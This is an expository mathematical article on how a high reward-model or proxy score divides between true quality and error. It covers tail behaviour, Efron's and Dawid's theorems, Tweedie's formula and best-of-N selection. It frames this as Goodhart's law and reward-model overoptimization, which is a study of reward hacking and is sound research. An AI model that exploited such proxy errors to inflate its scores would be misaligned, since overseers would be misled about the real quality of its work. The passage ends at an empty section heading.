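# How a High Proxy Score Divides Between True Value and Error

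## Splitting a high score into true value and error

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a language model's answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and it then gives any new answer a single number. Suppose a reward model scores several hundred answers to the same question. Most of the scores are within a point or two of the average, but one is six points above it. That answer may really be that good, or the score may be too high, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. But one can work out how the six points divide, on average over many similar cases, between the quality of the answer and the error in the score.

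The same problem comes up wherever a measurement stands in for something harder to observe, such as exam marks for learning or citation counts for good science. The answer depends mostly on how quickly true values and errors each become rarer as they get larger.

### The additive model

Let U be the proxy score, the number that one observes and selects on. Let V be the true value, the thing one wants and cannot see, and let X be the error:

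U = V + X

Writing U = V + X assumes nothing, since X is defined as U − V. The substantive assumption is that X is independent of V, meaning that errors have the same distribution among good answers as among bad ones. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, used the version with normally distributed noise as the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied the sum to reward models with much more general distributions, and they concede that independence probably fails in practice. For example, it fails if a reward model overrates long answers and long answers also tend to be better, or worse, than short ones. The independent case is still the best place to start, because there the shapes of the two distributions determine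 how a high score divides between true value and error.

The additive model needs V to be a number, but reward models learn from comparisons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical true reward exists when people only say which of two answers they prefer. The answers would still have an order, but "six points of quality" might mean nothing. The additive model fits best where V has its own units, such as the share of tests a program passes, and is an idealisation elsewhere.

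The split also depends on the population the answers come from. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start with a set of proposals, each with a true score and a measured one. They must choose a probability distribution over the set before they can define averages or correlations. For neural networks, the distribution could be over networks with random weights or over networks after 100,000 steps of training, and the two choices can give different results for the same measure.

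When the true value V and the error X are both normal, the points above average are expected to divide between them in proportion to their variances, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets out for reward models. Suppose a reward model whose errors have variance 1 scores an answer 4 points above average. If the quality of the answers also has variance 1, the expected gain in quality is 2 points. If the answers come from a model that writes nearly the same thing every time, so that quality has variance 0.25, the same score from the same reward model gives an expected gain of only 0.8 points.

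### How fast large values become rare

A term's excess is how far its average, given a high proxy score, lies above its ordinary average. For V at a score of exactly t, the excess is E[V | U = t] − E[V]. Because V and X must add up to t, their excesses add up to t − E[U], which is six points in the opening example.

Correlation is a poor guide to how a high score splits between true value and error. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true value implies that the error's standard deviation is about 48% of the true value's. This fixes the ratio of the variances but not how likely extreme values are. The tail function gives that likelihood: it is the probability P(X > t) that a variable X exceeds t, as a function of t.

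A distribution is light-tailed if its tail function falls at least as fast as some exponential, meaning that P(X > t) ≤ c·e^(−λt) for some positive c and λ. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if no exponential bounds its tail function in this way. *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) gives an equivalent test, which is that the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ above zero. Its examples include the Pareto distribution, whose tail function (κ/(t + κ))^α falls only as a power of t.

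The difference is easiest to see in the chance of getting one unit further, given how far one has already got:

| Distribution | Chance of passing 5, having passed 4 | Chance of passing 11, having passed 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.9% | 0.0025% |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 37% | 37% |
| Pareto (κ = 1, α = 3) | 58% | 77% |

Once a value has passed t, the probability that it also passes t + 1 falls as t grows for a normal distribution and rises for a Pareto. For the exponential distribution, with tail function e^(−λt), this probability is the same for every t, and a value that has passed t exceeds it by 1/λ on average. The exponential is on the border between light and heavy tails, though the definition counts it as light-tailed. The Weibull family, with tail function e^(−t^α), is heavy-tailed for α < 1 and light-tailed for α ≥ 1, with α = 1 giving the exponential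 case.

Most theorems about heavy tails need slightly more regularity than the bare definition supplies. A distribution of positive values is subexponential if two independent copies exceed a large t in sum about twice as often as one copy does alone:

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X₁ > t) → 2 as t grows

The lognormal distribution, in which the variable's logarithm is normal, has this property. The larger of the two copies also passes t twice as often as a single copy does, so a large sum nearly always contains one large term (the "single big jump"). Foss and colleagues regard heavy-tailed distributions without this property as pathological, and all those in common use have it.

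Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed errors. It can take only a finite number of texts as input, so its scores have a maximum, and a bounded variable is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still count an error as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. That seems reasonable, though it means that classifying an error as heavy-tailed requires a judgement about that range.

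### The distribution of V behind a high score

"Given a high score" can mean two things. Exact conditioning looks at the cases in which U equals t. Threshold conditioning looks at all the cases in which U exceeds t. Write f_V and f_X for the densities of the two terms. Under exact conditioning, the density of V at a value v is proportional to

f_V(v) · f_X(t − v)

f_V(v) measures how common the value v is in the population, regardless of score. If the true value is v and the score is t, the error must be t − v, and f_X(t − v) measures how common an error of that size is. A plausible explanation of the score needs both factors to be reasonably large. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) works from this product in the special case where V and X have the same distribution.

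When V and X are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of t = 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from V = 3 and X = 3 as from V = 0 and X = 6. The weights of these two splits are proportional to e^(−9) and e^(−18), respectively.

Under threshold conditioning the density of V is proportional to

f_V(v) · P(X > t − v)

and the second factor is now the chance that the error covers at least the gap between v and t. Kwa and colleagues build their proof for heavy tails on this expression.

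With light tails, the two kinds of conditioning give similar results because a score that passes a high threshold usually lands just above it. With heavy tails, the overshoot can be large. For the Pareto distribution in the table, it averages (t + 1)/2.

If the error is independent of the true value, threshold conditioning can never push the average of V below where it started, but exact conditioning can. P(X > t − v) never falls as v rises, because a better answer needs less error to pass the threshold, so threshold conditioning shifts weight towards larger true values. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. A score of exactly 8 then almost certainly means an error of +10 and a true value of −2, well below average. Across all cases with a score above 8, the average of V is about 0.06, slightly above its original mean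 of 0.

### Selection as conditioning

People who want a high score usually search for it or train a model to produce it. The mathematical models instead condition on the score being high. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who permits only states of a system whose metric reaches some level c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the threshold rise without limit and present this as a model of optimisation that doesn't specify the mechanism. Kwa and colleagues suggest a more literal reading, in which an agent picks at random among all the actions that score well enough.

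This approach is general, but conditioning only picks from a fixed population of answers, whereas training changes the model that produces them and so changes the population. How much that matters is partly an empirical question. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward, with selecting among its outputs. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for a similar improvement. But when they plotted true reward, measured by a larger reward model standing in for human raters, against proxy reward, the two methods looked fairly alike. Conditioning looks like a usable approximation to training, but only a first one.

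Best-of-N draws N answers from the same model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Sriraman and Block describe it as widely used, and it needs no training beyond that of the reward model. Each score can be replaced by its rank in the population, a number u between 0 and 1. All N draws fall at or below u with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) gives the full derivation. The winner's average rank is N/(N + 1), and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares its measurements against this curve.

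Best-of-N is close to threshold conditioning on the top 1/N of scores, because on average one of the N draws lands in that slice. The match is not exact, since for large N the winner falls outside the slice about 37% of the time. At N = 64, the winner's average rank is 0.985, compared with 0.992 for a random pick from the top 1/64, and the winner is above the 99th percentile 47% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a reward model can look fine on average and still fail among the top scores, where best-of-N selects, because a defect confined to the top percentile hardly changes any average.

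The threshold t rises slowly with N. If scores are normal, the threshold for N = 64, which marks the top 1/64 of answers, is about 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. Gao and colleagues went as far as N = 60,000, more than 900 times as many answers, which raises the threshold only to about 4.15. Theorems about t going to infinity may therefore describe scores that no practical amount of sampling reaches.

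Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues stress. Replacing every score with its exponential leaves the winning answer unchanged but gives U − V a completely different tail. A claim about the tail of the error therefore makes sense only after one fixes the scale on which V and an independent X add up to the score.

### What can happen as the score rises

As t grows without limit, the excess can divide in three ways. When both tails fall faster than any exponential, as with two normal distributions, the two terms usually share the excess so that adding one more unit to either would lower the probability equally, and V keeps rising with the score. When one tail is heavy and the other is sufficiently lighter, nearly all of the excess goes to the heavy-tailed term. If that term is the error, V falls back to its ordinary average, as Kwa and colleagues prove for subexponential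 errors. In the borderline case of an exponential error and a true value of limited range, the average of V rises by a finite amount and then stays constant however high the score goes, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang show for a V spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The split between V and error changes when V has a maximum. Gui and colleagues find that, with normal errors, the average of V rises to that maximum as the score increases, and error makes up the rest of the score.

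The terms "light-tailed" and "heavy-tailed" are also only a rough guide to how a large sum divides. Lehtomaa constructs a distribution with density proportional to e^(−x−√x), which falls faster than an exponential and so counts as light-tailed. But when two independent draws from it add up to a large number, one of them accounts for almost the whole sum.

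## How two light tails share the excess, 1886 to 2017

Most light-tailed terms share a large sum, and *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) gives an early measured example. Galton used family records to compare the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, and averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent". The average height was 68¼ inches. When a mid-parent was 3 inches above that, the children averaged about 2 inches above it, and the same two-thirds ratio held for short parents. Galton called this regression, and statisticians now call it regression to the mean.

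Galton attributed the regression to ancestry. A child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who as a group are of average height, and this dilutes the parents' deviation. But regression also appears from sons to parents, and inheritance doesn't run in that direction. When Galton started from the sons and looked up their parents, the mid-parents deviated only a third as much as the sons did, not one and a half times as much. His explanation for this was better. People near the average are so numerous that a very tall man is more often the unusually tall son of ordinary parents than the ordinary son of very tall parents. High proxy scores work the same way, because moderately good answers with a lucky error outnumber excellent answers with no error.

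### The normal split

When V and X are both normal, their shares follow from the product f_V(v) · f_X(t − v). Measure each term from its own average, and let the standard deviations be σ_V and σ_X. The product is then proportional to

exp(−v²/(2σ_V²) − (t − v)²/(2σ_X²))

The exponent is quadratic in v, so V is again normal. Its average is at the peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

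v/σ_V² = (t − v)/σ_X², and so v = t · σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²)

V's share of the excess is therefore its share of the variance. If V has standard deviation 1 and X has standard deviation 2, a score of 10 gives V = 2 and X = 8 on average. The error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, so its variance and its average share of the score are four times as large. Individual cases stay close to this split, with V having a standard deviation of about 0.9 around its average. That standard deviation is the same at a score of 100, where the average split is 20 to 80.

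This formula also accounts for Galton's one-third. Let U be a son's deviation from the average height, V the part that his parents predict (two-thirds of their own deviation) and X the rest. Half of Galton's population stood within 1.7 inches of the average, and half of the children of similar mid-parents stood within 1.5 inches of theirs. X therefore makes up (1.5/1.7)², or 78%, of the variance in U, and V makes up the other 22%. For a son 4.5 inches above average, V is 22% of 4.5 inches, or 1 inch. His parents' deviation is one and a half times V, so they are 1.5 inches above average, a third of his 4.5.

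Galton's recorded heights were also proxies for true height. Families often did not note whether they had measured with shoes on, and he estimated that half of the recorded heights were off by more than two-thirds of an inch. If those errors were normal and independent of height, they made up about 15% of the variance, and a man recorded as 6 inches above the mean was really about 5.1 inches above it on average.

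When the true value V and the error are both normally distributed, the expected value of V always lies between its ordinary average and the score taken at face value. *Updating Toward the Signal*, by Chambers and Healy, shows that this holds whenever both densities are symmetric and single-peaked and the error averages zero. That condition covers heavy tails as well as light ones, so it doesn't determine whether V gets nearly all of the excess or nearly none, which depends on the shapes of the tails.

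### The equal-slope rule

The equation for the peak has an interpretation that extends beyond the normal case. If we write each density as e^(−ψ), then ψ is minus the log density, and its derivative ψ′, the tail slope, is the rate at which the log density falls as the variable increases. For a normal V, the tail slope at v is v/σ_V², so the equation sets the tail slopes of V and X equal.

Take the score of 10 again and start from an even split, with V = 5 and X = 5. V's tail slope there is 5 and X's is 1.25. Moving a little of the sum from V to X saves 5 per unit and costs 1.25, so the new split is more likely. As one keeps going, the saving shrinks and the cost grows, until at V = 2 and X = 8 both slopes are 2 and there is nothing left to gain. For other densities, the same argument puts the likeliest split where

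ψ_V′(v) = ψ_X′(t − v)

The point of equal slopes can be either a maximum or a minimum of probability. The negative log-density of a split, ψ_V(v) + ψ_X(t − v), has second derivative ψ_V″ + ψ_X″. This is positive when both densities are strictly log-concave, meaning that their logarithms curve downward, and the point of equal slopes is then the most likely split. If both densities are log-convex, it is less likely than any nearby split. This is why two draws from Lehtomaa's density e^(−x−√x) do not share a large sum. Its counterpart e^(−x+√x) has a heavier tail but is log-concave, and two draws from it split a large sum about equally.

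Differentiating the rule with respect to t shows what happens to the next unit of score. V receives this fraction of it:

(1/ψ_V″) / (1/ψ_V″ + 1/ψ_X″)

For a normal term, 1/ψ″ is the variance σ² everywhere, and the fraction is constant. For other densities, 1/ψ″ changes along the tail and acts as a local variance. With these local variances, the normal formula still gives the split of each additional unit of score between true value and error, even where it gives the wrong split for the whole score.

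Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick (1993), in *Densities with Gaussian Tails*, proved that for a wide class of light tails the average split is close to the most likely one. They require ψ to be convex and the local standard deviation, 1/√ψ″, to be nearly constant over a distance equal to itself. Their proof finds the most likely split by Lagrange's method and then approximates the density near it with a normal density. Given a large sum, the terms are therefore approximately normal around the equal-slope split.

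They also show that the tail slope of the sum at t equals the slope the two terms share. In the running example U has variance 5, so its slope at 10 is 10/5 = 2, which matches the shared slope. This is useful because U is the only variable whose distribution can be observed directly. Someone who also knows the distribution of true values, say from a sample of careful human ratings, can find the v at which V has that slope without modeling the error separately.

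Few people seem to have noticed the 1993 paper. Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017), in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*, found only 27 citations of it on Google Scholar, most of them peripheral. They suspect this is because its analysis is heavy and its title is easy to misread, since the tails need not resemble those of a normal distribution. Their version works with tail functions instead of densities and avoids most of the convex analysis.

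### Fixed shares and shrinking shares

Suppose both densities fall like e^(−c|x|^β), with a common exponent β above 1 and constants c_V and c_X. The tail slopes are βc_V·v^(β−1) and βc_X·x^(β−1), and setting them equal gives

v/x = (c_X/c_V)^(1/(β−1))

V takes the same share of every large score t. When β = 2 and c = 1/(2σ²), this is the split for normal distributions. Asmussen and colleagues prove that the same shares determine the tail of the sum when the densities also contain a power of x.

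V's share depends on the exponent β. If the error has the same shape as the true value but twice the scale, V gets 28% of a large score at β = 4, 20% at β = 2, 11% at β = 1.5 and 0.05% at β = 1.1. As the tails get closer to exponential, even a moderate difference in scale gives nearly all of a large score to the term with the larger scale.

Sharing also makes large sums far more common than large single terms. Asmussen and colleagues show that the tail of the sum falls roughly like e^(−ct^β), with c smaller than both c_V and c_X. The sum of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6 about 11,000 times as often as one of them does alone. For subexponential variables, that ratio approaches 2 as the threshold grows.

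When the exponents differ, the shares are no longer fixed. Let V have a density like e^(−v⁴) and let the error be standard normal, with a density like e^(−x²/2). The tail slopes are 4v³ and x, so the likeliest split has x = 4v³:

| Score | V | X | V's share of the score | V's share of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 7.7% |
| 34 | 2 | 32 | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 260 | 4 | 256 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

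V grows without limit, but its share of the score goes to zero. When V doubles, the error grows eightfold. Asmussen and colleagues give the general form, in which V grows like a constant times x^η, where η = (β_X − 1)/(β_V − 1). Here η is 1/3.

The scores in the last two rows will never occur in practice, since a standard normal error exceeds 32 with a probability below 10^−224. The first row is the one that matters in practice. V's ordinary variance in this example is about 0.34, so under the variance formula V would receive a quarter of the excess at every score. At a score of 5, V's actual share is close to that, at 20%, but the next unit of score adds only 7.7% of a unit of true value. Someone who had fitted the variance formula to ordinary scores would therefore overestimate the gain from further selection well before the asymptotic theory became relevant.

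Swapping the tails reverses the result. If the error falls like e^(−x⁴) and the true value is normal, a score of 34 means a true value of about 32. A light-tailed error does little damage at high scores if its tail is lighter than that of V. The comparison extends to errors with several independent parts. Balkema and colleagues treat any number of terms by writing each one as a power of the common slope. The term whose tail has the smallest exponent grows as the largest power of the slope, so it makes up nearly all of a sufficiently large score.

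### The exponential border

An exponential density has the same tail slope everywhere, equal to its rate, so the equal-slope rule has either no solution or infinitely many. Suppose V and X are both exponential with rate a. The product f_V(v) · f_X(t − v) is then a²e^(−at) for every v in [0, t], so V is uniform on that interval given V + X = t.

On average the two terms still take half each, but few individual cases are close to an even split. At a score of 100, V lies between 5 and 95 nine times out of ten. If both terms were standard normal, V would lie between 48.8 and 51.2 just as often. Gamma distributions, whose densities are an exponential times a power of x, behave much like the exponential. Lehtomaa shows that for two identical gamma terms the distribution of V/t does not depend on t. Many gamma densities are log-concave, so log-concavity does not by itself make the split settle near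 one value. The local standard deviation of gamma densities grows in proportion to x, so Balkema and colleagues' theorem does not cover them.

Now let V have rate a and X a smaller rate b, so that large errors are more common than large true values. At a score of t, the density of V is proportional to

e^(−av) · e^(−b(t−v)), and so to e^(−(a−b)v), for v between 0 and t

As t grows, the upper limit on V stops mattering, and the distribution of V approaches an exponential with rate a − b. With a = 2 and b = 1, the average of V is 1/2 in the whole population and 0.97 at a score of 5. It never exceeds 1 at any score, and the error makes up the rest. This ceiling is higher when the rates are closer. With rates of 1.1 and 1, it is 10, while the population average of V is 0.91. If V has the smaller rate, the average error levels off instead, and the average of V rises by almost a full unit for each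 additional unit of score.

The ceiling comes from the factor f_X(t − v), which is proportional to e^(bv) as a function of v. Conditioning on the score multiplies the density of V by this factor, which favours larger values. This reweighting is an exponential tilt, and its strength b does not depend on t, so a score of 50 raises the estimate of V hardly more than a score of 20 does. Conditioning on the score exceeding a threshold gives the same limit, because the tail function of an exponential error has the same shape as its density.

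An exponential error of rate b also tilts other distributions of the true value V, as long as the average of e^(bV) is finite. A normal V keeps its shape under the tilt, and its average rises by bσ_V². An error of rate 1 lifts the average of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's V, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, from 0.5 to 0.58. Balkema and colleagues show that when the true value has the lighter tail, scores near a large t are A times as common as errors near t, where A is the average of e^(bV). If V is exponential with rate 2 and the error has rate 1, A is 2. A depends on the whole distribution of V, not just its tail.

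The tilt also gives a second way to understand the earlier cases. Near the most likely split, a smooth error density looks like an exponential whose rate is the tail slope at that point, so a high score tilts V by roughly that slope. For a normal error the slope is x/σ_X², so the tilt strengthens without limit as x grows. It moves a normal V up by σ_V²·x/σ_X², which is the normal split again. Asmussen and colleagues prove a general version for tails like e^(−x^β): tilting such a variable by its own tail slope at a large x moves its average to about x. For the common heavy-tailed errors, the slope falls to zero as x grows, and the tilt fades.

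Researchers use the same technique to simulate rare events. Ordinary sampling can take far too long to produce a very high score, so they draw the terms from tilted distributions whose means sum to t, then correct for the tilt with weights. Asmussen and colleagues prove that, for identical terms with these light tails, the method's variance is close to the lowest possible.

### Whether a higher score can mean a lower V

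In all of these light-tailed examples, the average of V rises with the score or levels off. Efron proved in 1965 that this holds for every independent pair with log-concave densities. More generally, he proved that if a quantity never decreases as V or X increases, its average given U = t never decreases in t. This applies to V and X themselves, so neither average falls. Since the two averages add up to t, each rises by between 0 and 1 for every unit of score. Oudghiri (2020) remarks in *Generalizations of Efron's theorem* that the title of Efron's paper, "Increasing properties of Pólya frequency functions", is a bit misleading, because log-concave functions are only the broadest of several classes that go by that name.

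The result for V requires only the error to be log-concave, whatever the distribution of V. Saumard and Wellner (2017) note this in their proof in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*. Ma (1999), in *On the posterior distribution of a location parameter*, gives a Bayesian version, in which V is an unknown parameter and U is a single observation of it.

The argument is short. Take two scores, t and a higher one t′. The density of V at the higher score, divided by its density at the lower one, is proportional to

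f_X(t′ − v) / f_X(t − v)

because f_V cancels. As v increases, the logarithm of this ratio changes at the rate ψ_X′(t′ − v) − ψ_X′(t − v). The tail slope of a log-concave density never falls as one moves to the right, so this rate is never negative. Going from t to t′ therefore shifts weight towards larger true values, and the average of V cannot go down. Neither can the average of anything that increases with V, such as the chance that a program passes a hidden test. The same reasoning works for threshold conditioning, since a log-concave density has a log-concave tail function.

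So a developer who knows that a reward model's errors are independent of quality and log-concave can select on higher scores without lowering expected quality. Efron's theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. The exponential pair with rates 2 and 1 satisfies all its conditions, yet V rises at most half a unit above its ordinary average. The theorem also applies to the error and to each part of it, since Saumard and Wellner's review, *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), states it for any number of independent log-concave terms. If an error is the sum of a bonus for length, a bonus for confident tone and random noise, all independent and log-concave, then the expected size of each part rises or stays level as the score goes up. The terms need to be independent because a sufficiently negative correlation between V and X can make one of the averages fall, even when both are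 normal.

If the error is not log-concave, a higher score is not guaranteed to be better news about the true value V. Chambers and Healy (2011) show in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* that for any V that has a limited range and is not constant, there is an error distribution under which a lower score is better news about V than some higher score. Their error distributions satisfy several natural conditions, so we cannot dismiss all such cases as oddities.

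A stricter cutoff can similarly lower the average true value of whatever passes it. Lagziel and Lehrer showed this, and *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) builds on Chambers and Healy to strengthen their result. In the earlier example, V is standard normal and the error is +10 or −10 with equal odds, as if a reward model added 10 points for one format and took off 10 for another. With the cutoff at −10, nearly all answers in the favoured format pass, along with the better half of the others, and the average V among the answers that pass is 0.27. Raising the cutoff to 0 excludes practically all of that better half but almost none of the answers in the favoured format, so the average V drops to about zero.

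## What statisticians learned about extreme observations, 1961 to 2020

Efron's theorem guarantees that the average of V does not fall, but it requires the error to be log-concave, and no heavy-tailed error is. Bayesian statisticians knew the heavy-tailed case as the problem of outliers. When a measurement U is far from what the statistician expected of V, either V is unusual or the measurement error is large. Bayesians call the distribution of V in the population the prior and its distribution given U = t the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to f_V(v) · f_X(t − v), the same product as before.

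Statisticians often dealt with outliers by discarding any observation too many standard deviations from the rest. De Finetti argued in *The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers* (1961) that a Bayesian needs no such rule. Every observation goes into the posterior, and discarding one is at best a shortcut when it would have had almost no influence. An observation's influence depends on what the statistician assumes about the errors.

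Heavy-tailed errors arise naturally when measurements vary in precision. If every error is normal but some readings are much noisier than others, and nobody knows which, the errors taken together have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Under one standard assumption about how the precision varies, they follow Student's t distribution, whose tail function falls like t^(−α), where α is the number of degrees of freedom. A reading that lies further from what anyone expected is more likely to be a noisy one, so it deserves less weight.

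### When the posterior returns to the prior

Dawid worked out when an extreme observation loses all its influence. His paper *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973) treats a single observation U of V, and his theorem has three conditions:

1. Far out, the error density is nearly flat over any fixed distance. For every h, f_X(x + y)/f_X(x) tends to 1 as x grows, uniformly over |y| < h.
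2. Beyond some point, the density never climbs back by more than a fixed factor. There are constants B and M such that f_X(y) ≤ M · f_X(x) whenever y > x > B.
3. The prior average of k(V) is finite, where k(v) is the supremum of f_X(x − v)/f_X(x) over all x.

Under these conditions, the posterior density of V tends to its prior density as t goes to infinity, so someone who sees an enormous score learns almost nothing about V.

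To see why, we can divide the product by f_X(t), which doesn't depend on v. The posterior is then proportional to f_V(v) · f_X(t − v)/f_X(t). Under the first condition, the ratio approaches 1 for every fixed v as t grows. The ratio can be far above 1 when v is very large, but the third condition keeps the total contribution from those values negligible. An exponential error fails the first condition because its ratio favors larger v equally strongly at every t.

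The standard example of a heavy-tailed error is the Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with α = 1 and has density 1/(π(1 + x²)). Its k(v) grows like v², so the third condition holds for any V with finite variance. The average of V also returns to its ordinary level if |V| · k(V) has a finite average.

At very high scores, the distribution of V can return to the prior even though its average does not. Suppose the error is Cauchy and V follows Student's t with two degrees of freedom, which narrowly fails the third condition. V has the lighter tail, and its distribution returns to the prior, but its average tends to π, about 3.1, instead of 0. At a score of t, the chance that V is itself close to t is about π/t. This chance shrinks to 0 as t grows, but because V is about t in those cases, they still add about π to the average.

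O'Hagan extended the analysis to samples of several observations in *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference* (1979). He called an error distribution outlier-prone if an observation loses its influence as it moves away from the others, and outlier-resistant if this never happens. Student's t is outlier-prone. The argument behind Efron's theorem explains why the normal is outlier-resistant. When errors are log-concave, as normal errors are, raising one observation never lowers the estimate of V, whatever the others are.

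With outlier-prone errors, enough agreeing observations can still outweigh the prior. Suppose V is standard normal and several independent scores, all with Cauchy errors, equal 10. An error of 10 has about a hundredth of the density of an error of 0, while a true value of 10 has e^(−50) times the density of a true value of 0. About eleven errors of 10 are therefore as improbable as one true value of 10. Under the full posterior, it takes twelve scores of 10 before V is more likely than not to exceed 8. This count assumes independent errors, and scores that all share one error count as a single score.

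### A score of 10 under four assumptions

The table shows the average of V at two scores. Every distribution is centred on 0 and has scale 1. The Laplace distribution has density e^(−|v|)/2, so it has an exponential tail on each side.

| True value V | Error X | Average V at a score of 3 | Average V at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1.5 | 5 |
| Laplace | Normal | 2.0 | 9 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.71 | 0.20 |
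| Cauchy | Normal | 2.3 | 9.8 |

The first row is the normal split with equal variances, so V gets half.

In the second row, the posterior density at a score of 10 is proportional to e^(−v − (10 − v)²/2) for positive v. The exponent equals −(v − 9)²/2 plus a constant, so V is almost exactly normal with mean 9 and standard deviation 1. The cutoff at zero has a negligible effect. The same algebra gives an estimate of t − 1 at any high score t, so the gap between the score and the estimate stays fixed.

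In the third row, the posterior density for a score of 10 is proportional to e^(−v²/2)/(1 + (10 − v)²). Around v = 0, where a standard normal V nearly always lies, the logarithm of the second factor rises at a rate of 20/101, or about 0.2 per unit of v, which raises the average of V by about 0.2. At a score of 20, the rate is only 0.1. The average of V peaks at about 0.75, for a score near 2.5, and then falls, so it is higher at a score of 3 than at a score of 10.

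The fourth row exchanges V and X from the third, so the error averages 0.2 and V averages 9.8. Dawid's theorem also holds with the two exchanged. If V has the heavy tail and the error's tail is sufficiently lighter, then at large observations the error returns to roughly its ordinary distribution and V increases with the observation. A Cauchy V has no average in the population, but it has one at any given score when the error is normal.

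If both V and X are Cauchy, the average of V at a score of 10 is again 5, by symmetry. But V lies between 4 and 6 in only 5% of these cases, compared with 84% when both are normal. Usually one of them is near 10 and the other near 0, and the score does not indicate which.

### Choosing the tails

Later statisticians used these results to build models that discount a chosen source of information when sources conflict. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe using heavy tails to resolve a conflict in favour of the source the statistician finds more credible. A statistician who distrusts the measurement gives the error a heavy tail, while one who distrusts the prior gives the prior a heavy tail. Gagnon takes the second approach in *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression*, where the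 prior is expert opinion that may conflict with the data.

People rarely know much about tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi made this point in 2009 about clinical trials, where earlier studies may reveal a good deal about the centre and scale of a prior but very little about its tails, which are crucial when prior and data conflict. They therefore recommend heavy-tailed priors, and suggest that the usual light-tailed ones should be called "dogmatic".

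That advice is sensible for an analyst who wants a cautious estimate, but it is less useful to someone who selects on a proxy score. Assuming a heavy-tailed error lowers the estimate of V for the highest scorers without changing their actual V, which depends on the actual errors. If those errors are normal, the cautious analyst in the third row of the table will estimate that an answer worth 5 is worth 0.2.

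For a long time, the theory also covered only fairly simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed it in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), when the results ranged from one observation of one unknown quantity to models with many location parameters. They judged that this did not begin to reach the complexity of models in routine use. Since then the focus has moved to regression. According to *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025), the main technical obstacle is controlling the limit of the integral that normalises the posterior. The simplest case in this literature, U = V + X, has been well understood since the 1970s.

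### Tweedie's formula

When the error is normal with known variance, one can find the average of V at every score without knowing the prior. Robbins published the formula in 1956 and credited it to Tweedie:

E[V | U = t] = t + σ_X² · (d/dt) log f_U(t)

Here f_U is the density of the proxy score. To derive the formula, write f_U(t) as the integral of f_V(v) · f_X(t − v) over v and differentiate. For a normal error, the derivative of f_X(t − v) with respect to t is −(t − v)/σ_X² times f_X(t − v). Dividing by f_U(t) turns the integral into an average:

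(d/dt) log f_U(t) = −E[X | U = t]/σ_X²

The expected error is therefore σ_X² times the tail slope of U. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls the estimate back from the score.

The tail of V now determines shrinkage at high scores. If V is normal, the tail slope of U is t/(σ_V² + σ_X²), and shrinkage grows in proportion to the score. If V is Laplace with scale 1, the slope levels off at 1, which gives the constant gap in the second row of the table. If the density of V falls like v^(−(α+1)), U has the same kind of tail and its slope is about (α + 1)/t, so the expected error is about σ_X²(α + 1)/t, which goes to zero as t grows. For the Cauchy V in the table, the expected error is about 0.2 at a score of 10 and 0.02 at a score of 100.

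Only f_U appears in the formula, and anyone with a large collection of scores can estimate it. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe a common method, fitting a polynomial to the logarithm of the density. But the formula needs the slope at the highest scores, where there are the fewest observations to estimate it from.

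They also describe a method by Coey and Cunningham that avoids estimating any density. The method randomly splits the data behind each measurement into two halves and uses the result from the second half to predict the result from the first. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the best prediction of the first result is also the best estimate of V given the second. This works for error distributions of any shape, but an error common to both halves would be mistaken for true value.

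Estimates of this kind need no further correction for selection if the prior is right, because someone who knows the score learns nothing more from the fact that it cleared a launch threshold. *Overcoming the winners curse* relies on this fact for experiments at Amazon, in simulations that draw true effects from a Student's t distribution and add normal errors.

### Heavy-tailed true values at Bing

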